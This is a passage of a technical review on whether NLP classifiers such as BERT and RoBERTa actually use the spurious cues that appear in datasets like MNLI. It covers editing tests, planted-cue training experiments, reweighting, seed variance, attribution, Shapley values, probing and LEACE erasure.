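For UNMASK, 3 points is the obvious margin because Ravuru and Srivastava already disregard smaller falls. A margin in log-odds would depend less on how confident the model was before the edit.

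*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that the data would support. For BERT and the rare cue, that margin is about 15 points, so the 27 pairs rule out only an average fall larger than that. That margin is as large as the largest shift for any of the ten MNLI cues.

For RoBERTa and the cue with "there" and "no", the smallest supported margin is about a fifth of the standard deviation. Ravuru and Srivastava do not publish the standard deviation, but the margin would be 3.0 points if it were 15 and 4.6 points if it were 23. As an example of a strong association that a model hardly uses, this cue, with an odds ratio of 5.39, is much better than the cue with an odds ratio of 10.01.

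Researchers still have to judge whether a margin calculated from the data is small enough to be useful. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports such margins only as limits on the size of an effect, and treats one result as inconclusive because its limit, 0.427, is too large.

### The sentiment results

UNMASK's results for film reviews look more like real evidence of little reliance, because the average shifts were well below 1 point. But Ravuru and Srivastava do not report the number of pairs or the standard deviations, so readers cannot calculate how large an effect these results rule out.

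The SST-2 tests probably included few pairs. The most common SST-2 cue occurs in 3.1% of the texts with the associated label, or about 78 of the 2,500 in a balanced sample of 5,000. The IMDB cues are more common, with coverage between 6% and 49%, so the IMDB tests may have included hundreds of pairs.

### What a claim of non-use should report

Researchers often make claims of this kind without the necessary evidence. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original. None came with a margin set in advance or with the individual results for the tasks. Singh proposes that such claims include a margin, a paired equivalence test, how often individual answers change, the required sample size and the individual results.

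A cue can have opposite effects on different items that cancel out in the average, so the rate of individual changes matters too. Similar cancellation occurred in one of Singh's comparisons between two compressed versions of a model. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but on 17.7% of the items one version was right and the other was wrong.

The table adapts these requirements to a claim that a model ignores a cue and compares them with what Ravuru and Srivastava report for MNLI.

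| A convincing claim should report | Ravuru and Srivastava report |
|---|---|
| The largest shift that counts as negligible, chosen in advance | A 3-point minimum for positive verdicts, but no equivalence test |
| The number of distinct pairs, and the number needed | Pairs for every cue; power for one |
| The mean, standard deviation and interval for each model | Mean shifts without naming the model; t and p for one seed of each |
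| How the shifts vary between pairs, including rises | No distribution of shifts |
| A test of the difference, if the claim compares models | Separate tests for BERT and RoBERTa |
| Evidence that the edits removed the cue and kept the label | An audit of five edits per cue |
| Evidence that the test can detect reliance | Significant shifts for BERT on the pairs used for RoBERTa's "immune" cues |

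In the audit, the reviewer judged that 98 of 100 edits across MNLI and the online comments had removed the cue correctly. This suggests that the edits generally worked, but five edits are too few to check a single cue.

Larger samples would have been affordable, since generating and checking all the MNLI edits cost about $7 in language model fees. At 1.0% coverage, the full MNLI training set would contain about 1,300 contradictions with the rare cue, enough for the 500 pairs an equivalence test would need.

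## Training experiments: planted cues, reweighted data and repeated runs

An editing test shows how one trained model responds to a cue, but not why it came to depend on the cue when another model trained on the same data did not. To study this, researchers train many models and vary one thing at a time: how easy the competing features are to learn, how strongly the cue correlates with the label, or the random seed.

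### Planting a cue beside a harder rule

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, built datasets with a target feature, which determines the label, and a planted cue. In training, the cue is present whenever the target feature is, but it can also appear alone. The researchers varied the share of these conflicting cue-only examples from 0% to 50% and checked whether the trained model still predicted the positive label when only the cue was present.

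They measured how easy each feature is to extract by its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to somebody who already has the inputs:

1. Divide the labelled examples into successively longer blocks.
2. Train a classifier on the blocks already sent, and use it to predict the labels in the next one.
3. Charge −log₂ p bits for each label, where p is the probability the classifier gave it.
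4. Add up the charges.

If a classifier learns the feature quickly, the later labels take almost no bits to encode, so the minimum description length (MDL) is small. Lovering and colleagues divided the MDL of the cue by the MDL of the target feature. A ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier to extract than the cue.

The first experiment used sequences of ten numbers and a small neural network without pre-training. The cue was always the presence of the number 2 anywhere in the sequence, which took about 400 bits to encode.

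| Target feature | MDL (thousands of bits) | Cue MDL / target MDL |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 397.64 | 0.001 |

With 200,000 examples and two possible labels, sending the labels without a classifier would take 200,000 bits. The labels for the last two features took more bits than that because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes.

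When the target was "contains a 1", the network ignored the cue completely once conflicting examples made up 0.1% of the data. It kept using the cue when the target was a match between the first and last numbers, even with a large share of conflicting examples.

The odds ratio could not have predicted this difference. Every positive training example contains the cue, so there are no positive examples without it, and the plain odds ratio is infinite in all of these datasets. It remains infinite even when half the examples are conflicting and only about a third of the examples with the cue are positive.

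Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pre-trained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 datasets generated from templates. In some datasets, the cue was a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical because "no" permits the later "ever". "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains a negation word, but it is ungrammatical because "not" is in a position where it does not permit "ever".

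For each dataset, they found the lowest share of conflicting examples at which the model labelled the test sentences almost perfectly (an F-score above 0.99). The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the cue, the smaller the share the model needed. The rank correlation between these two measures was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, an early text-generating model. When the target feature was easier to extract than the cue, the models did not appear to depend on the cue, even if it occurred with the target feature every time.

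These correlations are strong, but the two quantities are closely related to begin with. For the sentence datasets, Lovering and colleagues estimated the target feature's MDL by training a classifier to separate examples with both features from examples with only the cue. The fine-tuned model has to learn the same distinction from the conflicting examples, so a distinction that is slow to learn in one setting is probably slow to learn in the other. They also say they have not shown the relationship to be causal, and they did not compare MDL with the odds ratio on a natural dataset such as MNLI.

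### An odds ratio of about a million

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked which of two features a model uses when both predict every training label. They paired four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". The table shows sentences from one of the 20 resulting tasks.

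| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No | 0 |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No | 1 |
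| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes | 0 |

A model that learned the verb rule labels both test sentences correctly, and a model that learned to rely on "the" gets both wrong. The researchers scored each model by the Matthews correlation between its predictions and the test labels. The score is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic feature and −1 if it always follows the surface feature.

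They compared 13 RoBERTa models. They had pre-trained 12 of these themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The other was the public RoBERTa-base, pre-trained on roughly 30 billion words. They did 3,471 fine-tuning runs in total, varying the task, the learning rate and the amount of conflicting data.

Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for the linguistic features when the training data contained no conflicting examples, and even it followed the surface feature much of the time. In the tasks where the surface feature was the word "the", RoBERTa-base usually followed the linguistic feature, although "the" predicted every label. All the other models usually followed the surface features, except for sentence length, which most of them ignored.

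The smaller models could usually detect the linguistic features, even when they did not rely on them. Most models scored nearly perfectly on control tasks with only one feature, and Warstadt and colleagues excluded the results of models that failed a control. They conclude that a model needs far more pre-training to use linguistic features by preference than to represent them.

A few conflicting examples could change which feature a model relied on. In one task, the linguistic feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the surface feature was title-case capitalisation. RoBERTa-base needed 10 conflicting examples among 10,000 to rely on the verb. The models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and those pre-trained on 1 million words never learned to rely on it.

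If those 10 examples were split evenly between the labels, the training data for RoBERTa-base would look like this:

| | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Title case | 4,995 | 5 |
| No title case | 5 | 4,995 |

The odds ratio is (4,995 × 4,995) / (5 × 5), or about a million. After fine-tuning on the same 10,000 sentences, RoBERTa-base still classified sentences by the verb, while the other models classified them by the capitals.

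This is a plausible reason why BERT and RoBERTa could depend on different cues in MNLI. BERT was pre-trained on about 3.3 billion words, which is within the range of 1 billion to 30 billion where Warstadt and colleagues saw the preference change. But they did not test BERT. RoBERTa-base was also the only model they tested at the 30 billion scale, and it differs from most of the others in size and text sources, so the number of words may not be the only cause. They also warn that recognising entailment takes much more knowledge than finding an irregular verb, and that RoBERTa-base still relies on surface features in tasks like entailment.

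### Predictivity and availability

In language data, researchers can't easily change how accessible a feature is without changing its meaning. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* avoids this problem by using artificial inputs. It separates a feature's predictivity (how often the feature indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it).

Each input is a list of 100 numbers, the sum of two patterns. The strength of one pattern depends on a "core" feature that indicates the right label 90% of the time, and the strength of the other on a less predictive shortcut. The researchers made the shortcut more available by multiplying its pattern by a constant, which changes none of the information in the input. They then measured how far each model's decisions followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, and subtracted the same score for the best possible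 classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

The subtraction matters because the optimal classifier may use the shortcut too. A positive result means the model uses the shortcut more than its predictivity justifies.

In one experiment, the shortcut indicated the right label 85% of the time and the core feature 90% of the time, but the shortcut's pattern was 64 times as large. If each feature is treated as either positive or negative, the odds ratio with the label is (0.85/0.15)² ≈ 32 for the shortcut and (0.9/0.1)² = 81 for the core feature. Neural networks still relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and adding layers increased this bias. With a large enough difference in availability, a network could depend mainly on the less predictive feature.

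Linear models showed little of this bias. This is consistent with Puli and colleagues' proof that a linear classifier can favour a shortcut with large values, because the proof requires training data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, with enough noise columns for it to memorise the exceptions. Here the two classes overlap, and there are 3,200 training examples for 100 columns.

The paper also derives an approximate rule for a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, which rises with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when:

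a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. Under this rule, the less accurate feature has more influence once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. In a linear network, the same calculation gives no difference in sensitivity.

The researchers found a similar effect in photographs of birds, where the background often indicates the type of bird. Their image classifier relied on the background more than was justified by how well the background predicted the type. When they made the background less available, for example by removing its colour or enlarging the bird, the classifier did better on birds with an unexpected background.

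These results show that association alone does not determine use, but they don't provide a way to calculate the availability of "not" in an MNLI hypothesis. A word has no obvious equivalent of amplification, and a pre-trained model starts with its own ways of representing words. The rule also comes from a simplified network that is very different from BERT.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) continues this work with tasks in which the feature is a parity, meaning whether a group of bits has an odd number of ones. Longer bit strings make a feature less available. The paper lists several other ways to define a simple feature, including how well a linear classifier can detect it before training and the size of the smallest model that can learn it. According to the paper, these measures should agree in most practical cases because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe the feature.

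*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) defines a spurious feature as harmful for a particular model if the training task is easier for that model when the feature's association with the label is intact than when it is broken. By this definition, the same feature can be harmful for one model and harmless for another trained on the same dataset.

Ease of extraction also appears to matter when developers train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying correct labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tested this and reports that the training favors features that are easier to extract. For models that receive their examples in a prompt, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) notes that it is unclear how to apply the measure.

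Availability could help to explain UNMASK's results on MNLI. To detect the cue with the odds ratio of 10.01, a model has to combine a word such as "all" in the premise with a word such as "no" in the hypothesis, while it can detect the negation cue from a single word. The combination is probably harder to extract, but Ravuru and Srivastava did not measure this. The combination is also rare, which would make it harder to learn.

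### Reweighting thousands of words

If association in the training data caused a model's reliance on a cue, weakening the association and retraining should reduce that reliance. Serrano and colleagues tried this with thousands of words at once. They gave each training example a weight, chosen so that every word would be equally associated with every label:

weight of examples with the word and the label / weight of all examples with the word = 1 / number of labels

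They included every word that occurs in at least 100 training examples, except a few that never occur with one of the labels. They used an optimiser to search for the weights that came closest to satisfying all these equations together. During training, they then multiplied each example's loss by its weight.

The weights may have to be extreme. For the word "nobody" in SNLI, 2,368 pairs are contradictions and 13 are not. To balance this word alone, the 13 would need twice the total weight of the 2,368, so each would count about 364 times as much as a contradiction.

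The table gives the average gap between each label's share and an even split, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Words | Gap before reweighting | Gap after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 15.4 | 4.7 |

Reweighting failed on MNLI, where it made the associations stronger, so Serrano and colleagues did not train any models on the reweighted version. On SNLI, it reduced the average gap by only 30%, though the gap fell more for the words most strongly associated with a label.

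They then trained new models on the other three datasets and repeated their permutation test, which checks whether a model does better on examples where a word has its usual label. The table gives the p values.

| | RoBERTa-large, original data | RoBERTa-large, reweighted | LSTM, original data | LSTM, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10⁻²³ or less | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ or less | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
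| QNLI | 0.006, 0.024, 0.053 | 0.26, 0.37, 0.76 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| QQP | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ or less | 1 × 10⁻⁵ or less | about 10⁻⁶³⁸ | about 10⁻⁷⁶² |

Most p values rose, and accuracy on the validation data changed by only about a point. But the evidence of bias remained very strong for SNLI and QQP. Pre-training cannot fully explain this, because the LSTMs were not pre-trained. Serrano and colleagues write that the LSTMs' p values also rose, but the QQP value fell from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to about 10⁻⁷⁶².

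RoBERTa-large on QNLI was the only case in which the bias was no longer detectable. QNLI also had the largest proportional reduction in the gap, so we would expect this result if the associations had caused the bias. But the evidence was weak before reweighting too, and three non-significant results do not show that the bias was gone.

Serrano and colleagues suggest several reasons why the bias might survive. One is that there may be too little variety among the rare examples. Even if 13 pairs with "nobody" count as much as thousands of contradictions, they are still only 13 pairs, and a model may not learn from them how the word behaves in general. Some of the unusual examples may also be of poor quality, and large weights increase the influence of their faults.

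Another possible reason is that reweighting single words disturbs the balance of longer phrases. For 200 randomly chosen word pairs per dataset, the average gap grew from 5.9 to 12.2 points in SNLI, 13.4 to 17.3 in QNLI and 21.5 to 22.4 in QQP. A model might then learn the old association through phrases that contain the word.

This explanation is reasonable, but Serrano and colleagues did not test whether the models used those phrases. The large weights alone may have caused some of the increase. If one of the 13 pairs with "nobody" counts 364 times, every phrase in that pair becomes associated with its label. The increase was also small in QQP, where the evidence of bias remained strong.

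The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against balancing single-word statistics as a simple remedy than against the role of associations. It shows that a model can't be assumed free of the bias just because those statistics are balanced. A high odds ratio likewise does not guarantee that a model has the bias. Some of the remaining difference could also come from how difficult the examples are.

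Weakening the association between a feature and a label does not necessarily remove the feature from a model's internal states. Joshi and colleagues trained LSTMs on artificial data, varying how strongly a feature was associated with the label. When the correct label often depended on the feature, as it does with negation, the feature remained easy to extract from the models even with no association left. When the label did not depend on the feature, the feature became harder to extract as the association weakened.

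### Balancing with nine cues or ten

Researchers can also use retraining to check whether testing cues on a model is worthwhile. If a model does not use a cue, correcting for that cue should bring no benefit. Ravuru and Srivastava ran such a check on CivilComments. All ten of their cues passed the editing test when the edits removed several cues together, but the interjection cue narrowly failed for BERT when the edits removed it alone.

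They used Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a trained network. For each cue, they divided the comments into four groups by whether the cue was present and whether the comment was toxic. They drew equal numbers from each group, so the cue no longer predicted the label in the balanced data.

The test comments fall into 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of a label and one of eight identities, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. The outcome measure was worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any of these groups.

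| BERT model | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before retraining the last layer | 58.97% |
| Retrained with all ten cues | 70.67% |
| Retrained with the nine verified cues | 71.84% |

Leaving out the tenth cue raised the score by 1.17 points, a tenth of the improvement from using ten cues. The nine-cue score has a standard deviation of 1.94 points over three seeds. If the ten-cue score varies as much and the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

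With three alternatives to Deep Feature Reweighting, leaving the cue out (using nine cues instead of ten) changed the score by less than half a point, and it did not consistently help RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a cue the model does not exploit "adds noise rather than signal" to the groups. Their data are too limited to support this conclusion, especially since it is uncertain whether BERT ignores interjections.

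They also balanced IMDB film reviews on eight sentiment cues that had failed the editing test. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.07% to 91.85%. On other datasets, it rose by about 1 point for SST-2 and fell by 0.8 points for Yelp reviews and 3.7 for tweets. These results fit the view that there was little harmful reliance to correct, but they come from one seed, and accuracy on ordinary reviews would not show whether reliance had fallen.

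Which of two cue lists gave better results depended on the retraining method. With Deep Feature Reweighting, UNMASK's nine cues beat the ten words with the highest PMI, 71.84% to 64.80%. With product of experts, the PMI words did better, 69.34% to 65.96%. A gain after retraining therefore does not reliably measure how much the original model used the listed cues.

### The same data with another seed

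Repeated runs provide the most direct comparison, because the data, the architecture and every association between a feature and a label stay the same. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

The 100 models had similar accuracies on ordinary MNLI pairs, between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, their accuracies ranged from 0%, with every pair labelled as entailment, to 66.2%. The odds ratio between word overlap and entailment was the same for all 100 models.

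Ravuru and Srivastava found the same contrast on a smaller scale. When they trained BERT with product of experts, the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.31 points on matched MNLI and 4.08 points on HANS. For RoBERTa, the figures were 0.11 and 1.14. Similar accuracy on an ordinary test set is therefore weak evidence that two models respond to a cue in the same way.

Their editing results varied less. The average shift for the negation words was −7.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.7. But three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. If the shifts are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 11 points.

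Training with three seeds can also miss an unusual outcome. If one run in ten produced a BERT model that ignores negation words, three runs would have a 73% chance (0.9³) of producing none. It would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined whether such differences are gradual or whether the models fall into distinct groups. They took pairs of models fine-tuned on the same data and averaged their weights in different proportions:

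weights(t) = (1 − t) × weights of model A + t × weights of model B

As t goes from 0 to 1, the result changes gradually from model A to model B. For some pairs, the loss stayed low along the whole straight path between the models, while for others it rose partway, forming a barrier. On MNLI and two other tasks, the models formed clusters, with low loss on paths within each cluster and barriers between clusters. On diagnostic tests, one cluster behaved like a model that ignores word order, while another followed rules based on sentence structure.

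If models fall into clusters like these, an average over seeds can fail to describe any of them. For example, if removing a cue lowers the probability by 12 points in half the runs and by 0 in the other half, the average drop is 6 points, but no run had a drop of that size. A study should therefore report the result for each run as well as the mean.

### The range of reliance among equally accurate models

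In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) asked how much a model could rely on a feature and still predict well, rather than how much one model relies on it.

They first define the reliance of a single model, f, by replacing the feature's value in each example with its value in another random example:

MR(f) = expected loss with the feature's values exchanged / ordinary expected loss

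A ratio of 1 means that the exchange makes no difference. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR among all models of a certain type whose loss is within a margin ε of a good reference model's loss.

Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels and two features, the content of the sentences and a cue. Each feature indicates the right label 90% of the time for both labels, so each has an odds ratio of 81. One model could use only the content, and another could use only the cue.

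| Model uses | Ordinary error | Error with the cue exchanged | MR for the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Cue only | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Both models are equally accurate on ordinary data, so model class reliance for the cue ranges at least from 1 to 5. A training run could produce either model, and neither the cue's odds ratio nor the model's accuracy would show which.

Now suppose the content is right 99% of the time, the cue is still right 90% of the time, so its odds ratio is still 81, and their mistakes are independent. A model that uses only the cue has a 10% error rate, compared with 1% for a model that uses only the content. With a margin of one percentage point, the only acceptable rule based on these two features is to follow the content, and the range shrinks to exactly 1.

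Researchers can sometimes draw a conclusion about a model without testing its response to the cue. If the highest model reliance (MR) among sufficiently accurate models of the same type is close to 1, none of them relies on the cue much. If the lowest is well above 1, they all rely on it considerably. If the range is wide, researchers have to test the particular model.

For linear models and some other simple models, researchers can calculate or bound the range. They cannot search every possible setting of BERT's weights, so they can only train many models and measure how much each relies on the feature. The range they observe will usually be narrower than the true one, because training reaches only some of the accurate models. Exchanging values works better for a column in a table than for text, because inserting "not" into a random sentence may change the correct label.

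## Evidence from inside the model: attribution, probing and erasure

Editing a sentence or retraining a model shows how the output changes, but not what happens inside the model. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine its internals directly. Attribution methods score each input word for its contribution to the output. Probing tests whether the model's internal states contain information about a cue. Erasure removes that information and measures the effect on the output.

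### Scoring words with gradients

A neural network represents each input word as a vector. The gradient of a label's score with respect to that vector shows how much a small change in the vector would change the score. The simplest attribution method uses the gradient's length as the word's importance.

This method can miss a decisive word. If the model is already certain of its answer, a small change to any word may make almost no difference. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input, such as a row of mask symbols, to the real input:

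score(word i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f( b + (k/m)(x − b) ), for k = 1 to m

Here xᵢ is the vector of word i, bᵢ is the baseline vector in the same position, f is the model's score for the label, ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to word i, and m is the number of steps. If f rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over the first half of the path and then stays level, the gradient at the real input is zero, but integrated gradients still divides the rise of 0.8 among the words.

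Even an accurate attribution score would not settle whether a model relies on a shortcut. For example, if the premise is "The museum opens at nine each day except Monday" and the hypothesis is "The museum is not open on Tuesdays", the word "not" should get a high score for contradiction even in a perfect model, because the hypothesis would be entailed without it. Attribution can show that a model uses the word, but it can't show whether the model uses the word's meaning or only its association with contradiction.

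### Checking the methods with planted cues

Attribution methods also give conflicting scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods to one BERT prediction about a film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score.

To find out which methods to trust, they planted cues whose importance they knew:

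1. They invented tokens that did not occur in a dataset, inserted them into copies of its examples, and let the tokens determine the labels of those copies. This made the dataset 20% larger.
2. They trained one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
3. They tested both on new examples that all contained the planted cue. The first kind of model labelled at least 99.7% correctly, and the second kind scored 50%, the same as guessing.
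4. They ranked the words in each example by attribution score and checked whether the planted tokens came top.

The third step shows that the models used the planted tokens, since nothing else in those examples predicted the label. The researchers planted three kinds of cue: a single token, a token that indicated the label only when a second token was also present, and a pair of tokens whose order determined the label. They planted each kind in two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments, which gave nine combinations.

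The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, averaged over the nine combinations. Each method is shown at its best setting from the paper's main results. "Gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by the word's vector. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 98% | 61% |
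| Gradient × input | 44% | 82% |
| Integrated gradients | 65% | 88% |
| LIME | 83% | 85% |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

The results also depended on small technical choices. When the cue was an ordered pair in SST-2, integrated gradients found 71% of the planted tokens in BERT with a baseline of mask symbols, but only 14% with padding symbols. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking its length reduced the results for BERT to between 34% and 46%.

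These results come from one training run per model, and the planted cues determined the label completely, which made them much stronger than natural cues such as negation. The published scores also come only from models that used the planted cue, so they show how often a method finds such a cue, but not how often it gives a high score to a cue that the model does not use. A researcher would need to know both to claim that BERT does not use "never".

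Word scores are also unsuitable for some cues. Bastings and colleagues limited their test to particular words because highlighting a sentence can't easily show cues like word overlap. Four of the ten MNLI cues that UNMASK found concern overlap or length. Another five involve combinations or contrasts between the two sentences, and we can't tell from separate scores for "all" and "no" whether the model responds to them together.

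### Do complete models focus on the same words as hypothesis-only models?

Saxon and colleagues used gradients to compare two models for each dataset, one trained on complete pairs and one on a single sentence, usually the hypothesis. They used versions of RoBERTa for every dataset except a Chinese one, for which they used versions of BERT. They calculated the gradient length for every token and divided by the total, so that each model's scores for an example added up to 1. They measured the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores. For hypothesis-only models, they filled the premise positions with zeros.

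The average similarity was 0.64 on SNLI and 0.58 to 0.59 on the two parts of MNLI. Across datasets, its correlation with single-sentence accuracy was 0.57. Saxon and colleagues conclude that models trained on datasets with strong cues "tend to cheat".

A similarity of 0.58 is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a premise has 20 tokens and a hypothesis has 10. If the complete model gave all 30 tokens the same score, and the hypothesis-only model gave its 10 tokens the same score, the similarity would be:

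√(10/30) ≈ 0.58

Neither model would have singled out any word. The measure depends on the relative lengths of the sentences, so it can differ between datasets even if the models treat their cues the same way.

The correlation is also uncertain. If it includes all 17 test conditions listed in the paper, a 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, and some of those conditions overlap. The similarity of 0.28 for the dataset ANLI also looks odd, because the similarities for its three parts are between 0.51 and 0.56. An average over the whole dataset should lie within the range of its parts, unless the values come from different models.

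Two models can also give "not" a high score for different reasons. A hypothesis-only model can use the word only as a cue, while a model that also sees the premise may need it to compare the two sentences. The analysis is consistent with models relying on cues, but it does not identify any cue that a particular model uses.

### Shapley values and features that the model never reads

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model, the calculation starts with the average output and adds the features of one example one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when it is added.

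To calculate this, researchers must choose values for the features they have not yet added. The interventional version draws these values from the dataset, ignoring the features already added. The observational version draws them from examples that match on those features, so it preserves the correlations in the data.

This choice can determine whether an unused cue receives credit. Suppose a model's output is 1 if the content of two sentences suggests a contradiction and 0 otherwise. The model never reads the cue. Each feature is present in half the examples, and the two agree 90% of the time. For an example with both features, the expected outputs are:

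| Features added so far | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cue only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Content only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the observational version, adding the cue first raises the expected output by 0.4, because 90% of examples with the cue also have the content feature. Adding it second changes nothing. The cue's Shapley value is the average:

(0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2

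The content feature gets the remaining 0.3 of the total 0.5 rise. In the interventional version, the cue gets 0 and the content feature gets 0.5.

The cue's odds ratio with the model's output is 81 in this example. If the two features were unrelated in the data, the odds ratio would be 1 and the cue's observational Shapley value would fall to zero, even with the same model. An observational Shapley value can therefore reproduce the association that researchers are trying to distinguish from use.

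*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between the two versions should depend on the purpose. Someone studying relationships in the data may want correlated features to share the credit. The interventional version is better for determining whether a model relies on a cue. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that this version gives credit only to features the model uses.

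However, the interventional version may combine features that never occur together, and in text the result may not be a sensible sentence. The model's output for such an input could be a poor guide to how the model treats ordinary sentences.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) presents a version of Shapley values that accounts for how features influence each other. If one feature causes another, it can receive credit for its indirect effect on the output. If two features are correlated only because of a common cause, the causal values in the paper's linear example equal the marginal ones, which ignore the correlation. NLI data is probably closer to the second case, since the label that a worker had to write for influenced both the content of the hypothesis and its wording.

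### What a probe can detect

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. To probe for negation, they would record BERT's vectors for many MNLI pairs and train the probe to predict from each vector whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. High accuracy shows that the vectors encode this information.

Encoding is not the same as use. Suppose a model's final state consists of two numbers: h₁ is 1 if the sentences conflict and −1 if they don't, and h₂ is 1 if the hypothesis contains a negation word and −1 if it doesn't. The model calculates its score for contradiction as:

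4h₁ + 0h₂

A probe could detect negation perfectly from h₂, but changing h₂ would never change the score.

Most probes for negation should succeed, because the words are in the input and a model needs them to interpret the sentence. Joshi and colleagues' LSTMs still encoded a feature of this kind when it had no association with the label. A failed probe is not strong evidence that the model doesn't encode the feature, since a small classifier can miss information encoded in a more complex form.

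*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the internal states, passing the altered states to the rest of the model, and measuring how the output changes. In one experiment, the property was each word's part of speech and the output was a prediction of words in the text. If the model used part of speech, its predictions should get worse.

The paper reports that a probe's high accuracy on a property did not mean that the model used that property for its predictions. This finding concerns linguistic properties and word prediction, not cues in NLI, but it undermines any argument that a classifier must rely on negation because a probe can locate negation from its internal states.

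### Erasing a cue with LEACE

To remove a cue from internal states, researchers need to find where the model encodes it. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for information that a linear classifier could detect. For a cue that is either present or absent, it works roughly as follows:

1. Calculate the average internal vector for texts with the cue and for texts without it.
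2. Find a transformation that makes the two averages equal and otherwise changes the vectors as little as possible.
3. Apply it to every vector.

Once the averages are equal, no linear probe can predict the cue better than a probe that always gives the same answer, though a nonlinear probe might still succeed.

Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE to erase eight sentiment cues, such as "superb" and "stupid", from the internal states of a BERT model trained on IMDB film reviews. Editing these cues out of the reviews had barely changed the model's predictions, but erasing them internally reduced its accuracy from 92.07% to 72.22% on IMDB reviews, from 91.41% to 79.94% on Yelp reviews, and from 78.95% to 62.75% on tweets.

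These results seem to contradict each other, but a model that never encodes the individual words could produce both. Suppose its final state is a single number, s, which is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. One of UNMASK's IMDB cues is present when a review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". It occurs in about 18% of positive reviews and 4% of negative ones, so 82% of the reviews with the cue are positive:

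- average s with the cue: 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64
- average s without the cue: about −0.08

LEACE has to make these averages equal. Since s is the only number in the state, LEACE can do this only by removing s, which reduces the model's accuracy to 50%. If someone instead replaces "superb" with another expression of praise, the review is still positive, s is still 1, and the prediction stays the same.

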